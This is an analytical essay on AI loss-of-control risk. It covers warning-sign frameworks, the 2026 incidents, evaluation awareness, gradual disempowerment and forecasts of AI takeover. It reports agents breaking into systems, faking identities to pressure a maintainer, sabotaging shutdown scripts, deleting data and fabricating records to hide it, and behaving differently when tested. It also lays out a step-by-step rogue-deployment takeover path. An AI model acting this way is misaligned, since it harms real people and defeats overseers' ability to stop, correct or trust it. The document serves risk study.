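Containment is much easier at that stage than later. Another RAND paper, Michael Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), considers three last resorts: disabling electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from high-altitude nuclear explosions, shutting down the global internet, and releasing other software to hunt the rogue system. It finds that none could be relied on against an AI that had spread around the world, and that some could do enormous damage themselves. OpenAI could stop its agents in July largely because it controlled the computers they ran on. If agents were running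 on machines in several countries, a government would need cloud companies and other governments to act at the same time, which is hard to arrange after the emergency has begun.

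## Which observations would show that a threshold had been crossed?

An emergency plan helps only if people recognize the emergency in time, but RAND found no clear consensus on the best warning signs for loss of control. Most of the companies' thresholds describe what a model can do, whereas an official deciding whether to order a shutdown would need to know what losing control looks like.

### Seven indicators and five warning levels

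The most detailed list of warning signs comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapted a method that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to get early notice of attacks. Analysts work out what an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as building up military equipment, and then watch for it. The behavior to watch for is an indicator, and a documented case of it is an "indication". The seven indicators are:

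- scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that people didn't intend while appearing to cooperate;
- deception, or systematically giving people false beliefs;
- manipulation, which includes exploiting vulnerable users and pressuring operators for more access;
- self-preservation, or avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement;
- unauthorized acquisition of resources, such as permissions, network access or human help;
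- goal misgeneralization, or competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only during training;
- drift, or the gradual weakening of a model's safe behavior over time.

Goal misgeneralization is the least familiar of these. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin to the middle, the agent ran past it to the right end.

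The framework also has five warning levels above a baseline of zero:

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | No indications anywhere |
| 1 (low) | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 (medium) | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 (high) | Consistent patterns across different deployments; two or more indicators in the same system; behavior that is becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
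| 4 (severe) | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; or systems that operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5 (emergency) | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, with corrections failing and harm at scale; or a system that successfully pursues misaligned goals, with effects that spread through critical infrastructure |

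Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no position in February on which level the world had reached.

### Where the events of 2026 fall on the scale

On August 6, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, placed three sets of incidents at Level 2 in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). They were the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, the break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic had disclosed by then, and an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models.

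AISI gave models a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who saw through the attempt and refused.

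The Institute for Security and Technology counts three indicators in that one case: unauthorized acquisition of resources, deception, and manipulation. Its framework lists two indicators in a single case under Level 3, and three or more under Level 4. But the institute settled on Level 2 because the incidents had reached real systems and all involved unauthorized acquisition of resources.

Other readings are just as defensible. All the agents were taking tests at the time, which points to Level 1. But Level 3 fits the year as a whole better, because models from several developers behaved in similar ways and indicators appeared together. The behavior was also getting more sophisticated, since OpenAI reported that earlier models had given up when they met the same barrier in their closed test environment. Meta's and Google's break-ins, which came to light after the assessment, strengthen the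 case for Level 3. The second half of Level 4 also describes July's agents fairly well. Level 5 clearly doesn't, because OpenAI stopped them.

The scale is not much use in an emergency, because the same events can reasonably score anywhere from 1 to 4. This happens because the levels combine how dangerous a behavior is with where it happens. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find deception, self-preservation and scheming in the case of the Replit agent that deleted a database in 2025. The agent also made up more than 4,000 user records, which hid the deletion. So a coding assistant that one company could easily switch off already met most of the criteria for Level 4. But a model that could defeat every attempt to shut it down would stay at Level 1 as long as it had shown this only in a laboratory.

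The framework also counts ordinary bad work as a sign that people are losing control of AI. For example, it cites a study that found security flaws in about 12% of 7,700 files of AI-written code as a case of goal misgeneralization. Such flaws are a real and widespread problem, but they are little evidence of a loss of control. The seven indicators are a useful checklist for investigators, but the framework's levels don't reliably separate laboratory behavior from real danger.

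### Do current systems have the capabilities they would need?

A better approach is to judge a system's abilities, behavior and surroundings separately. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, does this. It argues that a severe loss of control requires AI systems that have the capabilities to undermine human control, tend to use them that way, and operate where they have the access to do harm.

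They judged that current systems showed early signs of the capabilities, "but not at levels that would enable loss of control". Agents reliably failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress. Models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, and had shown the ability to persist only in certain laboratory settings. When models tried to undermine oversight, they usually failed in basic ways or got caught. This judgment fitted the evidence at the time. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's findings up to the end of 2025, reports no evidence that models had spontaneously tried to copy themselves.

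Some of these supporting facts are now out of date. In July, OpenAI's agents kept a joint project going for days and regained access they had lost. One of the Claude incidents also bears on identity checks, because Mythos 5 needed an account to publish a software package, and registering required an email address, which required a phone number. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the model tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then found another way to register. The malicious package it published was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

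In September, a United Nations panel went further. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) concluded that the Hugging Face attack had combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. That sounds as if the conditions for loss of control have now been met. But they are conditions for almost any harmful unauthorized action, and how much capability an agent needs depends on the harm. Breaking into one company takes far less than resisting everyone who wants to stop you. The panel itself doesn't predict a severe loss of control. (It is also not an entirely separate voice, since Yoshua Bengio co-chairs it and chaired the February report.)

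*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the evidence more cautiously, as showing particular component capabilities but not that current systems can cause a full loss of control. This still seems right. The February judgment about severe loss of control holds after the events of 2026, although the gap has narrowed a lot in ten months. Nobody has publicly documented agents that kept running despite people's determined efforts to remove them.

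### Five signs that would be harder to explain away

AI systems now deceive people and break rules often enough that another example is little evidence that a threshold has been crossed. A more useful sign would be one that people would hardly ever see unless they were losing control of these systems.

| Sign | What people would see | Who could see it | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized agents survive a determined search | Agents keep running, or come back, after security staff cut their access and rebuild the machines | The company that owns the machines, cloud providers, invited investigators | No known case; in July agents returned after a cleanup, but OpenAI wasn't yet hunting for them |
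| Agents acquire money or computing power for their own use | Payments, accounts or machines that serve no task a person assigned | Banks, payment firms, cloud providers, AI companies | No known case; agents have taken access to finish tasks, and one tried to get money |
| Shutdown fails | Authorized staff try every normal way of stopping an agent and it keeps running | The operator, and anyone present at the attempt | Only partly, in experiments where models disabled a shutdown script |
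| AI research sustains itself | Equal improvements arrive at shorter and shorter intervals with the same staff and chips | AI companies, evaluators with internal data | Not shown, though METR thinks AI may have doubled the pace at Anthropic |
| People can't run a vital institution without AI | Staff can't restore an essential service during an outage or a drill | The institution, its regulator, the public | No known case; some evidence that individual skills fade |

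Each of these observations can have a harmless explanation. Many agents now have permission to spend money, so a payment by an agent is not a warning sign by itself. Even an unauthorized purchase may only be a shortcut to finishing a job. It would be more worrying if an agent kept the money or the machines after the job was over, and more worrying still if it used them to keep itself running.

A failed shutdown also needs careful interpretation. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 early trials so it could continue its task. Telling models more clearly that shutdown took priority reduced the sabotage but didn't eliminate it in every model. The result shows that some models will interfere with an off-switch they can reach, but not that anyone lost control, because the researchers could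 have turned off the computer.

A shutdown can also fail because staff overlook something, as happened in July when OpenAI missed a version of its research model. To an outsider, this might at first look like an agent resisting shutdown. Investigators would need to find out whether the agent had done anything to stay running.

Research that sustains itself is the hardest of the five to recognize while companies keep adding chips and staff, but it could give the earliest warning. If research were speeding up fast enough, an agent too weak to survive a search today might be replaced within months by one that could.

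### How much should a sign change an estimate?

The weight of a sign depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the sign is if the threshold has been crossed than if it hasn't. The calculation is easiest with odds:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose somebody thinks there is a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that a developer can no longer stop its agents. They then see a sign that would appear 80% of the time if this were true and 20% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 20 = 4, so the odds become 4 to 19, and the probability rises to 4/23, or about 17%.

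So even after a fairly good sign appears, it is still much more likely than not that people can stop the agents. To raise the probability that the threshold has been crossed above one half, a sign would have to be more than 19 times as likely to appear if it has been crossed as if it hasn't. For example, a sign that appears 80% of the time in the first case would have to appear less than about 4% of the time in the second.

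Each of the seven indicators is therefore weak evidence on its own. For example, researchers might have a 99% chance of finding deceptive behavior in at least one laboratory if the threshold had been crossed, and a 95% chance if it hadn't. Finding it would then raise the probability that the threshold had been crossed from 5% to only 5.2%.

If unauthorized agents survived a determined search, that would be very strong evidence that agents had become unstoppable, even if people would usually miss this sign. Suppose people would notice it in only 30% of the worlds where agents had become unstoppable, since the agents might hide too well for anyone to start looking. Suppose also that it would appear to happen in 0.5% of the other worlds, perhaps because of a careless search. The sign would then be 60 times as likely in the first group of worlds, and one confirmed case would raise the probability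 that agents had become unstoppable from 5% to about 76%.

These numbers are illustrations, and much of the disagreement about 2026 is about the true values. Cotra and Woodward agreed that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Woodward, who thought the system had done what it was asked, would presumably expect an attack like this from any capable agent in a hacking test, whether or not people were close to losing control. Cotra found it much more surprising. Neither can settle the matter by pointing to the attack again. It would help more to know how often agents behave this way in ordinary work, where nobody has asked them to hack anything.

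Counting incidents can also mislead. If two signs are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 4, they raise a probability of 5% to about 46%, because their ratios multiply to 16. This year's break-ins weren't independent. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that in the incidents it examined, some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. If one careless way of running tests explains most of the cases, the tenth case adds much less evidence than the first did.

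### Why a clean test reassures so little

The same calculation applies to reassuring evidence. Suppose a model passes a safety test that a harmless model would pass 95% of the time and a dangerous one 70% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 70 ÷ 95, or about 0.74, so the probability that the model is dangerous falls only from 5% to about 3.7%.

A failure on that test would matter much more. A dangerous model would fail it 30% of the time and a harmless one 5% of the time, so a failure would raise the probability that the model is dangerous from 5% to 24%.

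A dangerous model might pass so often because it recognizes the test and behaves well until it ends. If no model could do this, a dangerous one might pass only 10% of the time, and a clean result would lower the probability that the model is dangerous from 5% to about 0.6%. If dangerous models always recognized the test, they would pass as often as harmless ones, and a clean result on the same test would leave the probability at 5%.

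Repeating the test helps only if the results are independent. Ten independent passes would reduce 5% to about 0.25%. But a model that recognizes one test will probably recognize the next, so ten passes may provide little more evidence than one.

When UK AISI tested two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, neither spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. AISI called this its most encouraging finding but couldn't rule out that the models had behaved differently because they knew they were being tested. In its August risk report, Anthropic also listed as a limitation that models might recognize tests more often than it believed.

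Models' awareness of being tested seems to be growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures from Anthropic's own audits, in which an investigator examines a model's internal states as well as its output. The model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, and 32% for Opus 5.

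In a post, cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how the model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior, in either direction. The criticism is fair, because readers need to know that effect to put a likelihood ratio on the audit. If a model notices a test but behaves as it would have anyway, its awareness doesn't distort the result. Researchers with access to a model's internals could try to suppress its suspicion, run the same scenarios again and report how much worse it behaved.

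A model can also use the belief that nothing is real as an excuse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's hacking exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation. This is sensible, since the fake identities in July put pressure on a real person.

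Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models could tell they were being tested. The tests may also become less trustworthy. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that developers used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help fix the software that evaluated them, which would give a misaligned model a chance to tamper with it.

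The obvious alternative to testing agents beforehand is to monitor them while they work. However, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for AISI, reports that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

### A crossing without an event

All of this assumes that something noticeable happens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control without any rebellion, or even any single breakthrough in AI.

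The argument is that governments and economies serve people's interests as well as they do partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so people can bargain, strike, vote or refuse to cooperate. If AI systems come to do most of this work better and more cheaply, institutions will depend on people less and have less reason to respond to them. Each decision to hand over a task may be sensible, and a company that refuses may lose business to one that doesn't. The changes can also reinforce each other. For instance, companies that no longer depend on human labor could use their wealth to weaken the laws that protect workers.

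People might eventually be unable to change course even though no AI system had disobeyed anyone. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the related point that enough disruption can by itself make humans lose control, without any AI system gaining it. Most of the signs in the table would not reveal such a loss of control. There would be no unauthorized agents to find, and the off-switches would all work, but using them would do too much harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also describes gradual loss of control as having no single defining event. The February judgment by Bengio and colleagues is no reassurance about this, because it covers only cases in which AI systems actively undermine control.

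The natural objection is that people can take back the authority they have delegated. Poland abolished its scoring system for unemployed people, and Michigan reversed tens of thousands of automated fraud findings. A society that noticed it was losing influence could presumably do the same on a larger scale. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also argues that gradual scenarios like this one assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment or angry voters might well interrupt that progress.

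These are good reasons to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable. But Poland could drop its system easily because the clerks were still there and knew how to do the job. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumors without AI after several months of using it. One study over a few months is thin evidence of lasting decline, and the doctors could still do the work, but it suggests that people's ability to take back a task can weaken while everything appears to be going well.

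*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes situations in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. The distinction is important, but nobody can directly observe that regaining control is impossible. People can measure how much it would cost and whether that cost is rising.

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims a week. It once had 200 caseworkers who each handled 50, but AI now does most of the work and 20 caseworkers remain. If the office switched the AI off, they could handle 1,000 claims a week, or 10% of the total, provided they hadn't lost any skill. If hiring and training replacements took six months, about 234,000 claims would be waiting by then. The office could still go back to using human caseworkers, but doing so would seriously harm the people who depend on it.

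A regulator could test whether an office can still function without AI by running a drill in which staff work without it for a day or two each year. The regulator would record how much of the normal service the staff maintained and how many mistakes they made, and estimate how long full recovery would take. If that estimate rose from a week to a month to half a year over successive drills, it would be a clear warning, even if the office worked perfectly when it had AI.

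The drill should also check whether staff notice when the AI is wrong, because an office that no longer catches errors has lost some control even if its staff can still do the work. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

Drills can't measure everything that worries Kulveit and colleagues. An office may be able to work without AI but have no budget to do so, or a government may depend on companies that would fight the change. The best evidence of such obstacles comes from real attempts to withdraw authority from an AI system against the wishes of those who profit from it. A public record of these attempts, including how long they took and how many failed, would show whether delegation was becoming harder to reverse. One failure would be weak evidence of this, but a long run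 of failures across different countries would be hard to dismiss.

### What could outsiders check?

Dependence on AI is the easiest of the five signs for outsiders to check, because a drill that tests whether a hospital or power company can work without AI requires no access to a model. A regulator needs only the authority to order the drill and see the results. Such drills would cost less than the other checks, and they would be useful even if AI never became dangerous, because they would also prepare organizations for ordinary outages.

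Payments and the use of rented computing power leave records outside the AI companies. Banks and cloud providers could look for accounts that no identifiable person controls and report them. These checks would miss activity on machines in an AI company's own data centers, where agents already have a lot of access.

To check whether shutdown works, an independent inspector would have to be present while staff shut down agents that were doing real work, ideally at a time the agents couldn't predict. The inspector would also need a full list of what was running. OpenAI's overlooked research model shows that a company may not have such a list.

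Searching for unauthorized agents requires much deeper access. Investigators need a company's full records, including those from training and tests, and they need to know which agents leave no records. When Anthropic searched its own records, it first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, it found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the scan had missed. That incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and it surfaced partly because outsiders had asked to look. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

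Outsiders can't judge whether AI research is sustaining itself without knowing how many people and chips a company uses and how quickly its unreleased models are improving. METR got much of this from Anthropic in October but couldn't publish the most informative parts. If companies regularly gave a regulator these figures in a standard form, even if they kept them from competitors, the regulator could tell a lasting acceleration from a single quarter of fast progress.

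Detecting test awareness requires access to the model itself. Outside testers often get only "black-box" access, which means they see what goes into a model and what comes out. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that this is no longer enough to evaluate behavior such as deception, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and adapt. White-box access lets evaluators examine a model's internal workings. They would also need its raw written reasoning, and enough time to rerun a test after changing whatever revealed that it was a test. In their six days at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research didn't test how July's agents would have behaved in other circumstances.

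## What do forecasts of catastrophe within a few years claim?

By December 2026, nobody had publicly documented agents that survived a determined effort to remove them. Some researchers think it would be reckless to wait for such a case, because they believe people could lose control of AI within a few years or even months. Their forecasts cover different events and periods, and many are conditional, so two figures that seem to conflict may be compatible.

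### Christiano's forecast

Paul Christiano told Patel in November that an AI takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". In the same interview, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nothing slows development. Wells reports that Christiano, in his Toronto lectures, called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development goes as fast as possible.

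According to *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely* (Dellinger, 2026), he doesn't expect companies to go that fast. But he considers the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses, though he doesn't give a number.

His estimate rose quickly. In September, according to Dellinger, he put the chance that people would catastrophically lose control of AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He acknowledged that both figures were subjective. If by losing control he meant roughly the same thing as a takeover, his one-year estimate more than doubled in two months. The odds rose from 1:24 to about 1:9, which corresponds to evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. Constantin reports that he pointed to hundreds of new mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month, and to METR's findings at Anthropic.

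That is a moderate update, and the result depends heavily on the 4% he started with. Someone who started at 0.1% and gave the new evidence the same weight would have ended below 0.3%.

### What the numbers imply

Suppose the risk of a takeover is the same in each of the next three years, provided one hasn't already happened. If the total is 50%, the yearly risk *p* satisfies

(1 − *p*)³ = 0.5, so *p* = 1 − 0.5^(1/3) ≈ 20.6%

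A 20.6% risk of takeover each year adds up to 50% over three years, less than three times 20.6%, because the first takeover can come in a later year only if the earlier years passed without one. Seen from the start, the chance that it comes in the first year is 20.6%, in the second 16.4% and in the third 13%.

Christiano, who doesn't claim that the risk is constant, said in Toronto that much of it comes in later years, which would put the first-year risk below 20.6% even if developers went at full speed. That fits what he told Patel, that the one-year risk would be "significantly more" than 10% if they took no precautions that slowed them down.

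It is tempting to combine the 10% for one year with the 50% for three. The remaining two years would then need a risk of about 25% each, and Christiano would seem to expect the danger to jump in late 2027. But the 10% appears to be his overall estimate, which allows for the chance that companies or governments slow down, while the 50% assumes that they don't. The overall risk is an average over both cases:

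overall risk = (chance of full speed × risk at full speed) + (chance of a slowdown × risk with a slowdown)

An overall risk of 10% could mean a 50% chance that AI development proceeds at full speed, with a risk of 16% if it does and 4% if it doesn't. It could also mean a 20% chance of full speed, with a risk of 30% in that case and 5% otherwise. Someone who holds the second view has much more reason to campaign for a slowdown.

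Christiano's September figures can be combined because both were overall estimates. A 4% risk in the first year and a 15% risk over three years imply a risk of about 5.9% in each of the next two years, so he already expected the danger to grow.

The one-in-three figure is a forecast of capability. If a takeover required superintelligence, and superintelligence led to one by the end of the year in half the cases where it arrived, the risk of a takeover at full speed would be about 17%.

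### Why Christiano expects it

Paul Christiano's argument starts with the automation of AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as worrying that automation will rapidly increase "the quality and quantity of labor applied to AI R&D". That could start a feedback loop in AI progress.

Mathematics is his main example of how suddenly this could happen. According to Nichols (2026), in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, he argued in Toronto that AI had produced more mathematical advances in October than had been made in the previous decade, and asked what would follow if the same happened in machine learning. He concedes that machine learning is "messier" than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power, but says companies are investing far more in automating it.

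Progress in mathematics shows that AI can overtake experts within months once it reaches a certain level. It is weaker evidence that AI is about to reach that level in AI research. A proof is either right or wrong, and a computer can often check it. In AI research, someone has to choose which experiments to run on the available chips, and METR's staff found no use for any of the AI evaluations that models designed for them.

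Others expect the automation just as soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development substantially. They mean roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in their group, gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

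They changed their minds largely because of METR's October estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. But METR wouldn't have been surprised by any factor from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, AI would be speeding up progress by only about a quarter, and the forecast would lose much of its support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that the forecasts should have moved in this direction but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

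Christiano thinks people would probably lose control at some point during this acceleration. Much of the work would become too difficult for them to follow, so they would have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems. These systems would also be trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for scoring well. When OpenAI announced his appointment in September, Christiano wrote that such training could in theory lead agents to undermine human control, seek power and cover their tracks, and that recent incidents had shown this was more than a theory. The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence that agents can undermine control and cover their tracks, since the agents involved worked on falsifying their records. The evidence that agents seek power for its own sake is much weaker.

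Christiano worries about weak security mainly because it would make stopping harder. If a company slowed down because its models looked dangerous, a rival country could steal them and continue. According to Constantin, Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. Christiano estimates that better security would take at least months, possibly six to 12, and he wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until it is in place. He admits that few people share this view.

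He also doubts that companies and governments would notice the danger in time. Models can recognize tests and adjust their behavior, and AI could go from having moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough." OpenAI's response to the June 27 alert supports his view, since staff traced the problem to the right test and let it continue.

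*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarizes the scenario Christiano described to Patel. A group of rogue agents inside an AI company gains effective control of the company and copies itself outside. Billions of superhuman copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and overthrow the US government. Christiano thinks all of this could plausibly happen within six to 12 months, but stresses that the timing is uncertain.

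The argument for catastrophe within a few years holds only if AI research accelerates sharply, the resulting systems have goals incompatible with human control, and people fail to stop them. The evidence makes each of these a serious possibility, but it doesn't determine whether the combined risk is 2%, 10% or 30%.

### Cotra's forecast of a rogue deployment

Ajeya Cotra's forecast of August 2026 is narrower than Christiano's. She wrote that within six months, or by about the end of February 2027, frontier agents would likely be capable of keeping a hidden rogue deployment running inside an AI company. Whether they would try is a separate question, but she thinks another jump in agents' ambition, cooperation and deceptiveness like the one between early 2026 and July could motivate them to try hard.

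She also described how a takeover could follow:

1. Agents establish a hidden rogue deployment and keep it running.
2. They bring newer, more capable models into the group and try to align them with its interests.
3. The group weakens the company's security and monitoring, which makes it harder to find and remove.
4. The company hands more of its work to these models, until the group in effect controls the company and the development of future AI.
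5. Governments and militaries come to depend on the same systems, which lets the group seize physical power.

She applies "likely" and the six-month timeframe only to the ability to take the first step. She considers it plausible that the rest would follow, but doesn't give a probability. People who read the post as a prediction of takeover by February confused the two claims.

The difference can be large. Suppose there is an 80% chance that agents become capable of a rogue deployment, and a 50% chance that they then establish one. If each of the four later steps has a 50% chance of following the one before, the probability of a takeover is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5⁴, or 2.5%. If each has an 80% chance, the probability is about 16%.

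The higher figure isn't absurd, because agents that could fool a company's security staff for months would probably be good at the later steps too, and a failed attempt might be followed by others. But the fifth step requires governments and armies to give AI a great deal of authority, and they move slowly. The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command, for example, still needs approval from Congress.

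### Erdil's case for a longer wait

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. In the conversation itself, Erdil put the chance at 10% to 20% over the next three years.

They disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, a company has a fixed number of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. AI researchers find ways to use both far more efficiently, which produces better AI researchers, and the loop repeats until it has produced a decade of progress in perhaps six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to justify much confidence that the loop would run that far. It might stop early because the chips were all in use or because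 each improvement was harder to find than the last.

METR's estimate can't settle this disagreement, because a single doubling of the pace doesn't show that the gains will keep growing. Kokotajlo could reply that the doubling came earlier than even his group expected, which is some evidence for a strong feedback loop. But the disagreement is about what happens when people no longer do the research, and no company has reached that point.

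Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so he thinks it is as likely to come before then as after. This is consistent with his 20%. If an explosion would bring full automation with it, the remaining 30% or so covers the years between 2029 and 2040. Even so, he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the large online game store Steam and control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

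His 20% is the probability of superhuman AI within about two years, not of catastrophe. Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how well future AI systems would treat people and how reassuring it is that current ones mostly seem nice. Even so, Patel reports that they agreed the difference between their probabilities wasn't huge, and that society needs a plan in either case. That seems right. A 20% chance of superhuman AI that soon would justify expensive precautions, even for somebody who expected most such cases to end well.

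### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject much of this thinking. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades and with people in control throughout.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it, and getting people and institutions to adopt them. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Hospitals, courts and armies are likely to be at least as slow with AI, since mistakes there are serious and regulators intervene. A laboratory breakthrough therefore doesn't give AI control over much of the world.

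They also distinguish intelligence from power. A very clever system can still do little if people restrict its access, monitor it and keep ways to shut it down. They expect this kind of control to make up a growing share of human work. They also doubt that a system with badly wrong goals would ever receive great power, because it would first have to prove reliable in less important roles. People would stop using an agent that misunderstood simple instructions long before they would put it in charge of a factory.

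Much of the evidence from 2026 supports them. Utah's prescribing programs still involve hundreds of patients, and ordinary security measures, such as fully closing off the test environment, would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest inside AI companies, where adoption takes weeks rather than decades because the same people build the models and use them. Claude's role in Anthropic's research, for example, grew enormously within months. A model may also behave well in small roles because it recognizes that it is being tested. Their argument is stronger against the later stages of Cotra's chain, where institutions outside the industry would have to become dependent on AI. A sufficiently capable system might gain power without anyone's permission, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that intelligence alone would be enough.

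They don't give their own probability of catastrophe. They consider such estimates too unreliable to guide policy, and prefer measures that make society more resilient whatever happens.

### Superforecasters and expert panels

Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, have given much lower probabilities, but for much longer periods. The Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts for estimates in a tournament from June to October 2022. The median superforecaster gave about a 2% chance that AI would kill at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, compared with 12% for the median AI expert. The median estimates that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. The institute defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

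These figures can't be compared directly with Christiano's, because a takeover might not kill anyone. But even if only one takeover in ten killed that many people, his 10% would imply a 1% risk of mass death in the next year. That is about half the risk the superforecasters gave for the rest of the century, so the forecasts still disagree.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in October 2023. Different respondents saw different versions of a question about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment:

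- The median probability that future AI advances would cause this was 5%.
- When the question added "within the next 100 years", the median was also 5%.
- When it asked about human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, the median was 10%.

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause such an outcome, so the probability of it happening that way can't be higher than the total probability. The researchers' answers evidently depended on how the question drew their attention to the danger, so a difference between 5% and 10% in a survey like this means very little.

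In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a newer panel of AI experts to forecast capability. The experts estimated what share of their panel would, at the end of 2030, choose a "rapid" scenario as the best description of progress. In that scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The average answer was 23%. The question measures probability only indirectly, but the experts didn't regard such progress as the most likely outcome.

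These answers all came before the July break-in and METR's October estimate, so the same people might answer quite differently now. Superforecasters in particular have tended to underestimate AI progress.

### Capability, loss of control and death

Few of the short-term forecasts give a probability of mass death. Christiano calls it "reasonably likely" that many people would die in a takeover, and he told his Toronto audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. The second claim could be true even if most of them will probably die of something else. Cancer, Canada's leading cause of death, accounts for about a quarter of deaths there, so an AI accident would be the most likely cause if its lifetime probability were above roughly 20%.

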